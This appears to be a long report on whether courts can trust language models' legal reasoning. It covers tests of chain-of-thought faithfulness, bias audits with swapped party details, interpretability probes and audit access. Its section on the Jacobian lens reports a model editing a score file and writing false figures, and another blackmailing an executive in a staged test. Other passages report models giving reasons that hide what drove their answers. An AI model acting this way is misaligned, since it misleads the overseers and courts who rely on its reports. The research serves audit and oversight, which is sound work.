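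Courts have ways of reducing disagreement between judges. Important appeals go to several judges, who try to persuade one another, and lower courts must follow binding precedent. Once an appeal court has ruled for the first tenant, the second tenant's lawyer can cite the ruling, and a trial judge who departs from it has to explain why. A model has no access to its decision from an earlier run unless somebody puts it in the input. The experiments with GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggest that a model given the first decision would follow it closely. Later results would then be more uniform, but if the first decision had been one of the 10% that went the wrong way, they would repeat the error until a higher court corrected it.

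## Do a model's stated reasons show how it reached its answer?

A party who wants to appeal starts with the judge's reasons. In *Judicial Requirements for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, Linna and Linna (2025) say that when a machine helps to decide a case, the parties, higher courts and the public must be able to examine every step of its reasoning. A language model can easily write out reasons, but even good ones do not show what led it to its answer. The models that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested gave defensible reasons for opposite answers to the same question.

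Many recent systems, called reasoning models, write a long passage of working, which researchers call a chain of thought, before their final answer. The model generates this passage like any other text, although it looks like a record of deliberation. The passage can affect the answer because the model has it as input when it writes the answer. Other parts of the input can also affect the answer, even if the passage doesn't mention them.

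### Faithful, plausible and correct

Suppose a model decides an eviction case for the landlord and writes that the tenant's three late payments were a serious breach of the lease. The explanation is plausible if readers find it convincing, and legally correct if the law does treat three late payments as a serious breach. It is faithful only if the late payments led the model to its answer. If the model would have ruled for the landlord anyway, for instance because of the tenant's name, the explanation is unfaithful even if it is legally correct. An explanation can also be faithful but wrong, as when a model misreads the lease and bases its decision on the misreading.

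Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, warn that plausible but unfaithful explanations can lead people to trust models too much. Checking that the answers are right does not remove this danger. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, inserted a flawed argument at the start of a model's reasoning, then checked whether it changed the model's conclusion and whether the rest of the text was consistent. Sometimes a model dropped the flawed argument without comment and gave the right answer, so its stated reasoning did not lead to its answer. After accounting for differences between the 12 models and seven kinds of task, they found no reliable link between accuracy and faithfulness.

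### Planting a hint

The usual test of faithfulness gives the model a reason to change its answer and then looks for that reason in the explanation:

1. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question and records the answer.
2. The researcher asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. If the model switches to that option, the researcher counts the hint as having influenced it.
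4. The researcher reads the explanations in those cases and counts how many acknowledge the hint.

If a hint changes 30 answers and 12 of the explanations acknowledge it, the faithfulness rate is 40%.

Turpin and colleagues established the approach in 2023 by showing that features such as an expert's suggested answer influenced models whose explanations never mentioned them. In 2025 Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints in 25% of the cases where they had influenced it, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

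Young ran a similar test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions. Hints changed 10,276 answers. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. Young also searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for telltale words such as "professor", which is a cruder measure because it counts any mention of the hint. The table shows six of the models.

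| Model | Hint acknowledged, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Hint words in the reasoning | Hint words in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 89.6% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

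The last column probably matters most to courts, since a lawyer or judge is likely to copy the final answer into a draft without the reasoning. A draft copied from GPT-OSS-120B's final answers would never have mentioned the hint, although the model's reasoning nearly always did. A court that wants to know what influenced a model should therefore also ask for the reasoning, if the user or vendor kept it.

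The 74.8% faithfulness rate for DeepSeek-R1 is almost twice the rate that Chen and colleagues reported. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reported 59%, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Young's hints were more explicit than Chen's, the model may have changed in the meantime, and the graders may have applied different standards. A second way of grading Young's 10,276 cases gave 82.6% instead of 69.7%. Some answers may also have changed by chance between the two runs, in which case the model was not at fault for leaving out the hint. A vendor's faithfulness rate therefore means little without a description of the hints and the grading. In all of these tests, though, the models failed to mention some influences.

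How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its kind. They acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key in 79.4% of the cases where it had influenced them, but the professor's opinion in only 53.9%. The lowest rate, 35.5%, was for a claim that the model itself had given the same answer in an earlier conversation. The last two hints resemble what a model might encounter in a judge's chambers, where a clerk could mention the judge's first impression or paste in an earlier draft.

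A newer model's reasoning can be harder to monitor than its predecessor's, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports for GPT-6 Astra.

### The same dispute with a different tenant

In a legal version of the test, the hint would be a fact about a party that should make no difference. Suppose a tenant paid late three times in two years, and the landlord may evict her only for a "substantial" breach. In one version of the file she was born in Ohio, and in the other in Honduras. The model finds for her in the Ohio version, and the stated reason is that three late payments out of 24 are minor and she always paid in the end. It finds against her in the Honduras version, and the stated reason is that three late payments form a pattern that a landlord need not tolerate. Her birthplace appears in neither judgment. Both describe the payments accurately, and a lawyer could defend either.

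One such pair proves little, since the model might have changed its answer on a second run of the same file, so the test needs many disputes. Suppose the researcher runs 1,000 tenants' cases in both versions and the result differs in 85. If birthplace made no difference, about half of those 85 should favour each tenant. If 60 favour the Ohio tenant and 25 the Honduran one, chance is an unlikely explanation, because it would produce a split that uneven less than once in a thousand such tests. The researcher then reads the reasons in the 85 pairs to see whether they cite birthplace.

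In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) applied this method to seven models' decisions on hiring, loans and university admissions. In one pair of loan applications, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the applicant's debts relative to income, and approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same debts. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision changed, only 12.4% of the responses cited religion as a reason.

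Most of the effects Arcuschin and colleagues found were a few percentage points, and those for gender and race favoured women and minorities. Another model wrote the variations, so other details that changed along with gender or race could partly explain these directions. The researchers leave open whether each effect is unfair.

A model's mention of a trait also doesn't show whether the trait influenced its answer. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned loan applicants' backgrounds, sometimes to call them irrelevant. Arcuschin and colleagues count a trait's influence as disclosed if the model dismisses the trait as "not a factor", but not if it merely repeats the trait from the file. A judge on appeal would probably read such a dismissal as an assurance that the trait played no part, but the text alone cannot prove that.

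### Tests on legal questions

Researchers have changed personal details in legal cases too. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) tests the fairness of models' judicial decisions by varying details such as the presiding judge's religion and whether the defendant has a private lawyer. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models play jurors in the same criminal cases with defendants of different backgrounds. Wu collected 432,000 decisions with their rationales and measured how the severity of the verdicts changed.

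The closest legal counterpart to the planted-hint test changes the law in the question instead of the party. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) gave seven open models the facts of cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked whether the facts violated Article 8 of the European Convention, which protects private and family life. They then asked the same about Article 3, which bans torture and inhuman treatment. They told the models to name the legal authority they relied on. Across this and three other kinds of legal task, the models named the right authority in 67–100% of their answers. But switching the article changed the verdict in only 31–59% of the human-rights cases, depending on the model.

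An unchanged verdict may be correct, because the same facts can violate both articles or neither. Sadhu and colleagues therefore also examined cases where the correct answers differed. On confidentiality agreements, each model changed its answer in half to two-thirds of the 12 such cases it faced. In the rest, at least one of the two answers was wrong. That is a serious failing, but it does not prove unfaithfulness, because a model may have relied on a clause and misread it.

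In another test they replaced the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe" and asked the models to pick the case's holding from five options. The choice changed in at most 21.7% of cases. The surrounding text may have been enough to identify the holding, and a law student might well have given the same answer. The samples were also small, usually 30 cases per model, and rewording the human-rights question changed 14–23% of verdicts. Still, the results give some reason not to assume that a case cited in a model's judgment affected the result, even when the case is real and relevant.

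Asking a model which source mattered most is not a reliable way to find out. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B a set of documents for each of 200 questions and asked which one, if removed, would change its decision most. Removing the documents one at a time showed that the model had picked correctly for only 26% of the questions. A lawyer who asks a research tool which case most affected its answer may get a similarly unreliable reply.

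Han and colleagues rated results on legal questions as faithful more often than results on other subjects (70.2%, compared with 50.3% overall). They suggest that legal argument allows several defensible routes to an answer, so a model can follow an inserted flawed argument without contradicting itself. But they count a model as unfaithful if it openly rejects the flawed argument and keeps its original answer, which is what a careful lawyer would do. The legal questions were also multiple-choice, so the figure is weak evidence about full judgments.

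### Judges may also decide first and explain later

Defenders of models can reply that human judges do the same. Joseph Hutcheson, a federal judge in Texas, wrote in 1929 that judges really decide by hunch and that the reasoning appears only in the opinion. In Spamann and Klöhn's experiment, sympathetic details about the defendant appeared to sway federal judges, whose written reasons never mentioned them. *The Judge Variable* (2025) describes work by Medvedeva and colleagues that predicted case outcomes with 65% accuracy from factors outside the law, such as who the judges were. (Part of that may come from different judges hearing different kinds of case.)

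On this view, whether a judgment stands depends on whether its reasons are good law and supported by the evidence, regardless of where those reasons came from. This reply is convincing for legal errors. If a model bases an eviction on a repealed statute, the appeal court can see the mistake in the text without knowing how the model works. The parties also get a public statement of the law that they can challenge, whoever or whatever wrote it.

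The reply is much weaker where the law leaves a choice. An appeal court could uphold either judgment about the late-paying tenant, because "substantial" allows both results. Yet appeal courts are also supposed to check that improper factors such as race played no part, and they can detect such an influence only if the reasons or something else in the record reveals it.

Careful reading does little to reveal what a model has left out of its stated reasons. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), which reports an experiment on moral judgments, found that people noticed missing steps in a model's reasoning less reliably than contradictions or invented facts. Their trust also depended more on whether they agreed with the verdict than on whether they had spotted an error.

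Courts have the same difficulty with human judges, which is one reason the law has other safeguards. For example, judges must withdraw from cases in which they have a personal interest, and a party can ask them to. No comparable disclosure would reveal that a model treats tenants from Honduras differently. But a model can decide the same file again with only the birthplace changed and no memory of its first decision, which a judge could not do. Researchers can also look for the birthplace's influence in the model's activations instead of its text.

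Reasons also help lawyers to advise the next client. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether models' explanations have this value. They asked 18 models for decisions on matters such as medical diagnoses and moral dilemmas. Other models then tried to predict the decision in a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

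gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations contained information about how the models decide. They were also more useful than explanations of the same answers written by other models, including stronger ones. This is good evidence against dismissing stated reasons altogether, though none of the seven datasets concerned court cases.

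Most of the wrong predictions remained even with the explanations, and 5–15% of explanations misled every predictor. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, explaining that when the numbers were equal it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve. A lawyer who relied on the stated principle would have predicted that it would go straight again.

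## What can be learned by looking inside a model?

A model that rules against a tenant from Honduras may mention only her late payments, but it still processes the word "Honduras" in her file. Anyone who has the model's weights can record its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes the file. Researchers interpret these numbers in three main ways. A probe tests for one concept the researcher has chosen. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activations into features without the researcher having to specify them in advance. Circuit tracing follows how some features affect others and, through them, the answer.

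### How the three methods work

A probe takes in the activations from one layer and returns the probability that a concept is present. To train one, a researcher collects passages with and without the concept, records the model's activations for each, and fits a simple formula:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations and w is a list of probe weights, one for each activation. Without changing the language model, the probe multiplies the two lists item by item and adds up the results and a constant b. The function σ then converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. With activations of 1.5 and 1, probe weights of 2 and −1, and a b of 0, the total is 2 and the probability is about 88%.

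A probe can find only a concept for which somebody has labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, and it tries to undo the mixing of concepts that superposition causes. In the basic design, which Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, it takes in the activations h for one token and computes

f = ReLU(W·h + b)

ĥ = D·f + c

The first line, the encoder, turns h into a much longer list f of feature strengths, and ReLU sets any negative strength to zero. The second line, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original activations from the features, using one pattern per feature stored in D. (The letters b and c stand for constants.) Training adjusts W, D, b and c to make this total as small as possible:

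|h − ĥ|² + α·Σf

The first term measures how badly the decoder rebuilt the activations. The second penalizes every active feature, which pushes most of them to zero, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

In the earlier toy layer with two numbers, a passage about both arbitration and insurance produced (−1, 0), which looked like the opposite of immigration. A well-trained autoencoder with three features would return 1 for arbitration, 1 for insurance and 0 for immigration. But the features would be labelled only 1, 2 and 3, so somebody has to read the passages that activate each one and work out what they have in common.

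Circuit tracing uses the features from several layers, as the model processes one input, to produce a diagram of which features influenced which. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is possible because each layer adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream. A researcher can therefore split the total into contributions. A common way to estimate a contribution is to multiply the strength of an earlier feature by the rate at which a later feature changes with it. If a "spider" feature has a strength of 2, and each unit of it raises an "eight" feature by 0.3, it contributes 0.6. Anthropic used this kind of tracing to develop its account of how familiar names suppress a refusal.

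These estimates only suggest which links are worth testing. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) say that a researcher who claims to have found a circuit must also test whether the later features depend on the earlier ones.

### Looking for 26 trade-secret factors

In the most direct legal test, Zhang and Ashley asked whether the activations of three small open models contain signals for each of CATO's 26 factors. Real cases usually involve several factors, so they had a language model write passages of two to four sentences about one factor each. In one, a biotech company keeps its specifications on a shared drive with no access controls, which illustrates F19, the absence of security measures. A second model labelled every passage and a third settled disagreements. This produced 6,992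 passages with a factor and 901 without any. A person checked 220 of them without seeing the labels, and 217 matched.

Zhang and Ashley trained probes on about half of the passages and tested them on the rest. They scored the results by AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen passage with the factor scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. For example, if two passages with the factor score 0.9 and 0.6, and two without it score 0.7 and 0.2, the passage with the factor scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

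At the best of three layers, the probes that used all the activations in a layer scored at least 0.998 for every factor in every model. Zhang and Ashley then used ready-made sparse autoencoders to test how few features would be enough. The table gives the average AUC across the 26 factors at each model's middle layer.

| Model | Five random features | One selected feature | Five selected features |
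|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.551 | 0.944 | 0.986 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.534 | 0.954 | 0.988 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.578 | 0.950 | 0.986 |

The autoencoder for the larger Qwen model has 65,536 features at each layer, yet a single feature usually carries most of the information about a factor. This makes inspection manageable for a lawyer, who can look at five features and see how much each one raised or lowered the score for a given passage.

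A readout with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms when a factor is rare. Each factor appears in roughly 135 of the 3,961 test passages. A readout that caught 90% of those passages and wrongly flagged 10% of the others would correctly flag about 120 passages and raise about 380 false alarms. Zhang and Ashley acknowledge that they should also report precision and recall.

Their more important caveat is that another classifier they trained, which had no access to any language model and simply counted words and pairs of neighbouring words, also scored almost perfectly. Passages about reverse engineering tend to use phrases such as "taken apart" that passages about bribery do not, so a probe could score 0.998 by detecting those phrases. The probe results therefore show that the activations contain enough information to tell the passages apart, as any record of the words would, but not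 that the models represent the legal concept.

A harder test would change the legal facts and keep the words. Consider these two sentences:

- "An engineer could learn the formula from the plaintiff's product but not from the defendant's."
- "An engineer could learn the formula from the defendant's product but not from the plaintiff's."

They contain exactly the same words, but only the first describes a plaintiff whose secret is open to reverse engineering. Zhang and Ashley propose future tests with contrasts like this and with full judicial opinions, where facts are disputed and spread over many pages. Until someone runs these tests, the 26 signals are promising candidates.

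### Information that a model contains but may not use

Even a probe that passed the harder test would not answer an auditor's main question, which is whether a tenant's birthplace affected the ruling. Any competent model must represent the birthplace in some form, if only to repeat it when asked, so a probe for "Honduras" would succeed either way.

An auditor can learn more from a failed probe. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that might flatter users by adapting to their politics. If no classifier could predict from the model's activations whether a user had said they were conservative or liberal, that would be better evidence against this behaviour than any number of sample conversations. But the argument depends on how thoroughly the researchers searched, since a simple probe can miss information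 stored in a complicated form. The argument also cannot help in the tenant's case, because the birthplace is in the file.

To find out whether a model uses a feature, a researcher has to change the feature and see what happens to the output. This is called an intervention. The usual edit to the activations is

h′ = h + (s′ − s)·d

where s is the feature's current strength, s′ is the new strength and d is the feature's pattern from the decoder. Setting s′ to zero removes the feature, and raising it amplifies the feature. The formula adds only the change, for a good reason. An autoencoder never rebuilds the activations perfectly, so a researcher who substituted the rebuilt version would also delete whatever the autoencoder had failed to capture, and could not tell which of the two changes had altered the answer.

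### How an auditor could test F16

Factor F16 applies when others could learn the plaintiff's information by reverse engineering, and favours the defendant. In Qwen3-8B, the single feature that best predicts F16 is number 790 at layer 9. Zhang and Ashley ran no interventions, but an auditor could run one as follows, using the controls that Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend.

1. The auditor asks trade-secret lawyers to label new passages, including near misses such as the second sentence about the engineer. If feature 790 responds equally to the near misses, it tracks the vocabulary and the label "F16" is wrong.
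2. She writes disputes in which reverse engineering matters, ends each with "The court should rule for the", and records how probable the model makes "defendant" compared with "plaintiff".
3. She deletes the sentence about reverse engineering and records the new probability. This shows whether the fact affects the answer at all.
4. She puts the sentence back and changes only feature 790, giving it the strength it had in the shortened file.
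5. She changes an unrelated feature by the same amount, and checks that editing feature 790 leaves other answers alone, such as whether the defendant signed a confidentiality agreement.
6. In disputes that do not mention reverse engineering, she raises feature 790 to its usual strength and sees whether "defendant" becomes more probable.

Suppose she gets these invented results for one group of disputes:

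| What she changed | Probability of "defendant" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% |
| Deleted the sentence about reverse engineering | 40% |
| Lowered feature 790 only | 45% |
| Changed an unrelated feature by the same amount | 59% |

Suppose the defendant loses 20 percentage points when the fact is deleted and 15 when the feature is lowered. That would be good evidence that much of the fact's influence passes through feature 790, or at least through something the edit disturbs.

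If lowering the feature had no effect, the auditor could not conclude that the model ignores reverse engineering. Models often carry the same information along several routes, so the answer may not change when one is blocked. The five-feature results also suggest that a single feature rarely represents a whole factor.

A successful edit can also mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues, which a toy layer with two numbers can illustrate. The first number is 1 when the secret is open to reverse engineering and −1 when it is not, but no later layer uses it. The second number controls the answer but is normally zero. Suppose a researcher believes that the concept lies along the diagonal between them. Editing a "no" passage to match a "yes" passage in that direction moves the activations from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The answer changes because the edit switched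 on the second number, which plays no part in ordinary use. Using naturally occurring strengths, as in step 4, makes such accidents less likely but does not rule them out.

Whether two factors have separate features also depends on the model. In Qwen3-1.7B, the best feature for F16, which applies when the product could be reverse-engineered, is also the best one for F25, which applies when the defendant did reverse-engineer it. These are different facts in law, but an edit to that feature could affect how the model handles both. In Qwen3-8B, the best features for the two factors are separate.

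### Flagging invented names during writing

Probes may be more immediately useful as alarms. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to estimate, as a model writes each token, how likely that token is to be part of an invented name, date or citation. They had models write long answers to thousands of questions, some of which asked for references or were based on landmark court cases. Claude Sonnet 4 then looked up each name, date and citation on the web and labelled it as supported or not. The probes learned to predict those labels from activations in layers near the model's output.

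On long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, a simple probe reached an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for the best rival method. That method has the model answer several times, groups the answers by meaning and treats a wide spread as a sign of guessing, so it needs far more computing than the probe. Obeso and colleagues raised the probe's AUC to 0.90 by training it together with small additions to the model's weights, though this can alter what the model writes. The results were almost the same on medical questions that the probes had not seen in training.

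At a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of genuine items, the improved probe caught 72% of the invented ones. Its usefulness depends on how common inventions are. In the tests of ChatGPT described earlier, the best model got 1.23% of its citations wrong in ways that a database search could expose. If the probe worked equally well there, 1,000 citations would include about 12 bad ones. The probe would catch nine of them and raise 99 false alarms, so only one alarm in 12 would be correct. At GPT-5.1's error rate of 6.57%, about one alarm in three would be correct. A lawyer could not safely file a brief just because the probe flagged nothing, since it would miss more than a quarter of the inventions.

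The labels contain errors too. In a test with planted mistakes, the labelling system found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the correct items. So some of the probe's apparent false alarms may be invented content, and some of its apparent successes may be errors.

Obeso and colleagues say the probes are not yet reliable enough for high-stakes work. They also tried making a model stop and answer "I don't know" whenever a probe flagged a possible hallucination. The model's remaining answers were more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers.

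The probes trained on long answers worked nearly as well on short trivia questions, but those trained on trivia had an AUC about 0.10 lower on long answers. A vendor's test on short questions would therefore be weak evidence of how well an alarm performs on a brief.

A probe attached to one model also worked on text written by another, usually with an AUC within 0.02 to 0.04 of that model's own probe. A court with no access to the model behind a filing might therefore be able to check the text by running it through an open model. However, all five models in the experiment were open models with at most 70 billion weights, and the probes did worse on text from larger models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a small model may lack the information its probe needs to identify a large model's correct statements.

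Misrepresented authorities are a bigger gap in the method, which looks for invented items. When the lawyer in *Jakes v. Youngblood* cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule it does not contain, every name was real, and the error lay in the relationship between two genuine items. The probes did sometimes flag longer phrases, including a false detail in a legal passage about where something happened, and had some success spotting wrong answers to mathematics problems. Nobody appears to have tested them on legal holdings.

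### Are sparse autoencoders worth the trouble?

Lamsiyah and colleagues find that studies of sparse autoencoders often disagree because they use different tasks and compare autoencoders with different alternatives. The strongest reason to use an autoencoder is that it can reveal something nobody thought to look for. An auditor who suspects bias by birthplace can train a probe for birthplace, but that probe cannot reveal that the model also responds to the name of the tenant's lawyer. An auditor can also use one autoencoder for many questions instead of training a new probe for each. Zhang and Ashley's discovery that related factors share a feature is a small example of what an autoencoder can show.

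Several results count against them:

- For a concept that the researcher can already name, an ordinary probe often does as well or better. In one classification study, much of the autoencoder's apparent advantage disappeared when the researchers gave it a stronger conventional rival.
- In a test of making a model answer in a chosen language, direct edits to the activations scored 84.5 and edits through an autoencoder scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the autoencoder may not be responsible for the whole gap.
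- A researcher cannot usually check whether the features are the right ones. In an experiment on artificial data made from 128 known patterns, one common design recovered 98.4% of them when it could use 20 features at a time, but only 23.4% when it could use 50.
- Autoencoders fitted to models with random weights have earned interpretability scores similar to those for trained models in several tests. Such scores cannot prove that a feature reflects something the model learned.

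An inactive feature can also mislead an auditor. On some inputs, a specialised feature activates in place of a general one that also applies, which researchers call absorption. For example, a feature for "confidentiality agreement" might stay at zero for a non-compete contract with a secrecy clause because a narrower feature activates instead. An auditor who saw the zero could wrongly conclude that the model had not detected the clause.

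The survey recommends starting with a well-tuned probe when the target is known and using an autoencoder for exploration. The trade-secret results fit this advice, since full-activation probes scored at least 0.998 and single features averaged about 0.95. An expert who only wants to know whether a model has registered a factor would therefore have little reason to start with an autoencoder.

### Reading words from the middle layers

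In July 2026 Anthropic researchers published a method that avoids both labelled examples and unnamed features. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which returns a ranked list of words for the activations at any layer. The Jacobian in its name is a table of rates of change:

J = average of ∂h(final)/∂h(layer)

The matrix J measures how much, on average across 1,000 texts, a small change in the activations at one layer alters the activations at the last layer, for the same token and all later ones. Multiplying a set of activations by J and then applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every word in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those that such activations generally make the model more likely to write, either immediately or later in the text.

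The researchers also tested whether the model uses these patterns. Anthropic's summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

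Another experiment shows why an auditor has to test the specific task a court is concerned with. Researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the model's internal "Spanish" pattern with the "French" one. The model then answered French when asked to name the language, and Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, evidently because the same information was available by another route that the edit did not change. By analogy, a birthplace pattern that has no effect when a model summarises a tenant's file might still affect how it decides her case.

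The lens has also revealed behaviour that a reader of the output could miss. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was asked to improve a system's performance score and instead edited the file that held the score. The lens ranked the word "manipulation" highly while the model wrote the false figures. In a staged scenario that gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an incentive to blackmail an executive, the lens showed the words "fake" and "fictional". The model never made the threat in normal runs, but it sometimes did when the researchers suppressed the patterns linked to those words. A legal model tested on invented disputes may therefore behave differently on real ones.

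These are a developer's findings about its own models, and the lens is imprecise. It works on single tokens, but a word such as "reverse-engineerable" takes several, and its output is mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. According to Anthropic, the patterns it finds account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, so a discriminatory influence could lie in the rest. Outsiders can try the method because the company released its code and a demonstration on open models, and *J-Space*, an independent explainer, reproduces a small example.

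### Who gets to look

All of these methods require a model's activations, and most companies that sell leading models do not give customers or courts the weights needed to compute them. An outsider can usually only type in a prompt and read the answer. Casper and colleagues call this black-box access and argue that it is too little for a rigorous audit. As of early 2024, they knew of no outside audit of a leading proprietary model in which the auditors had much more access than this.

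Advocates of looking inside a model argue mainly that nobody can try every input, so tests can find faults but cannot prove that there are none. A developer who knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without removing the fault. An auditor who sees only outputs cannot tell whether a good answer came from the model or from a filter placed after it.

White-box access, which includes access to the weights and activations, lets auditors search for harmful inputs much more efficiently. They can use gradients to calculate which changes to the input would do the most damage, while a black-box tester has to guess. They can also run probes and interventions, or train the model a little further to see whether an unwanted ability comes back. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have documents about the training data and the developer's own tests, so they know where to look.

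Companies object that auditors could leak the weights or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues answer that a developer could give auditors access without giving them a copy. It could let them run their programs on its own servers, or invite them to a secure room on its premises, as nuclear operators do for international inspectors. Confidentiality rules could also bind these auditors, as they already bind financial auditors. These answers are reasonable, though Casper and colleagues concede that nobody has yet designed a remote service that is both secure and flexible enough. The rules on disclosure determine whether a judge could order a company to provide one.

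Another objection is that black-box tests are better evidence of what matters. When lobbying over the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a more careful case for black-box tests, noting that they carry fewer risks, work on any kind of model and show how the system behaves in practice. It treats black-box access as the minimum for any informative audit, but leaves open when an auditor needs more access.

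The answer probably depends on what the court wants to know. To find out whether a model treats tenants from Ohio and Honduras differently, an expert can run 1,000 files through it, once with each origin, without access to the weights. The result would be more persuasive than a probe's. The weights become important when the expert has to explain the difference or judge whether it will recur in untested kinds of cases. Casper and colleagues do not claim that white-box access is enough, since an auditor may be incompetent or depend on the company for work.

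Auditors don't need a vendor's permission to look inside an open model, and a court system could insist on one for its own tools. But the F16 test needs trade-secret lawyers to write and label the passages, and researchers who can edit activations without misreading the results, and few courts or litigants could easily hire both. The three models in the trade-secret study have at most 8 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Feature 790 also belongs to one autoencoder at one layer of one model, so when a vendor replaces the model, the auditor has to start the search again.

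## What can a court check without opening the model?

A clerk who receives a brief can look up everything it cites, even though she seldom knows which program helped to write it and almost never has the program's weights. If the court uses a language model itself, its staff can also ask it a question, change a fact and ask again, then compare the answers. These black-box tests range from looking up a citation, which takes a minute or two, to running a proper trial of a tool before a court adopts it, which needs hundreds of test cases and people who know the right answers.

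### Checking the citations

CourtListener's free lookup service can find the citations in a passage and report which ones are in its database. Like any database search, it exposes only invented cases and mismatched names.

Some programs screen references without consulting any database. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) describes one trained on 69,557 academic references written by ten models. The program gave an invented reference a higher risk score than a real one about 88% of the time. It relied partly on clues that case citations lack, such as the number of authors, so it would need new clues for legal work.

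Liu and colleagues tested whether AI can do the harder checks. Their benchmark, LePhantomCite, has 1,300 short excerpts with 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 contain one of the five types of error described earlier. A thousand excerpts come from the pre-ChatGPT appeal briefs, and the researchers planted errors in half of these. To make a false quotation, for instance, they replaced a word or two with synonyms, changing "falls within those carve-outs" to "resides within those exclusions". The other 300 are the holdings from *Large Legal Fictions* that the researchers had checked by hand.

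The researchers had GPT-5 work through the excerpts as an agent, meaning a model that uses tools and chooses its own next step:

1. It lists the citations, quotations and legal claims in the excerpt and marks each one as pending.
2. It looks up a citation in CourtListener.
3. If the case is there, it opens the opinion and searches for the quotation or claim. If not, it tries a keyword search or the web.
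4. It marks the item as correct, false or still pending, then chooses another step, up to a limit of 30.

GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, although the typical excerpt had only two citations. On the 390 excerpts set aside for testing, its recall (the share of real errors it found) was 84.4% with the tools and 58.2% without them. The table gives recall by error type for GPT-5 and a weaker agent.

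| Type of error | Number in the whole benchmark | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 158 | 100% | 100% |
| Case name mismatch | 189 | 100% | 100% |
| Verbatim misquote | 167 | 95.2% | 78.6% |
| Content misrepresentation | 416 | 83.2% | 60.3% |
| Incorrect pincite | 177 | 52.8% | 18.9% |

These figures leave out the false alarms. Precision, the share of alarms that point to real errors, accounts for them, and the F1 score combines precision P with recall R:

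F1 = 2PR / (P + R), so P = (F1 × R) / (2R − F1)

GPT-5 had a recall of 84.4% and an F1 score of 55.0% on the same excerpts. Calculating precision from these figures gives (0.550 × 0.844) / (1.688 − 0.550), or about 41%, which matches the 40.8% that Liu and colleagues report.

A clerk using GPT-5 would therefore find that most of its alarms are false. In a stack of filings with 100 errors, it would raise about 207 alarms, 84 correct and 123 false, and miss 16 errors. Another agent, Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8, had a precision of 76.1% and a recall of 62.8%. On the same filings, it would raise only about 83 alarms, 63 of them correct, but miss 37 errors.

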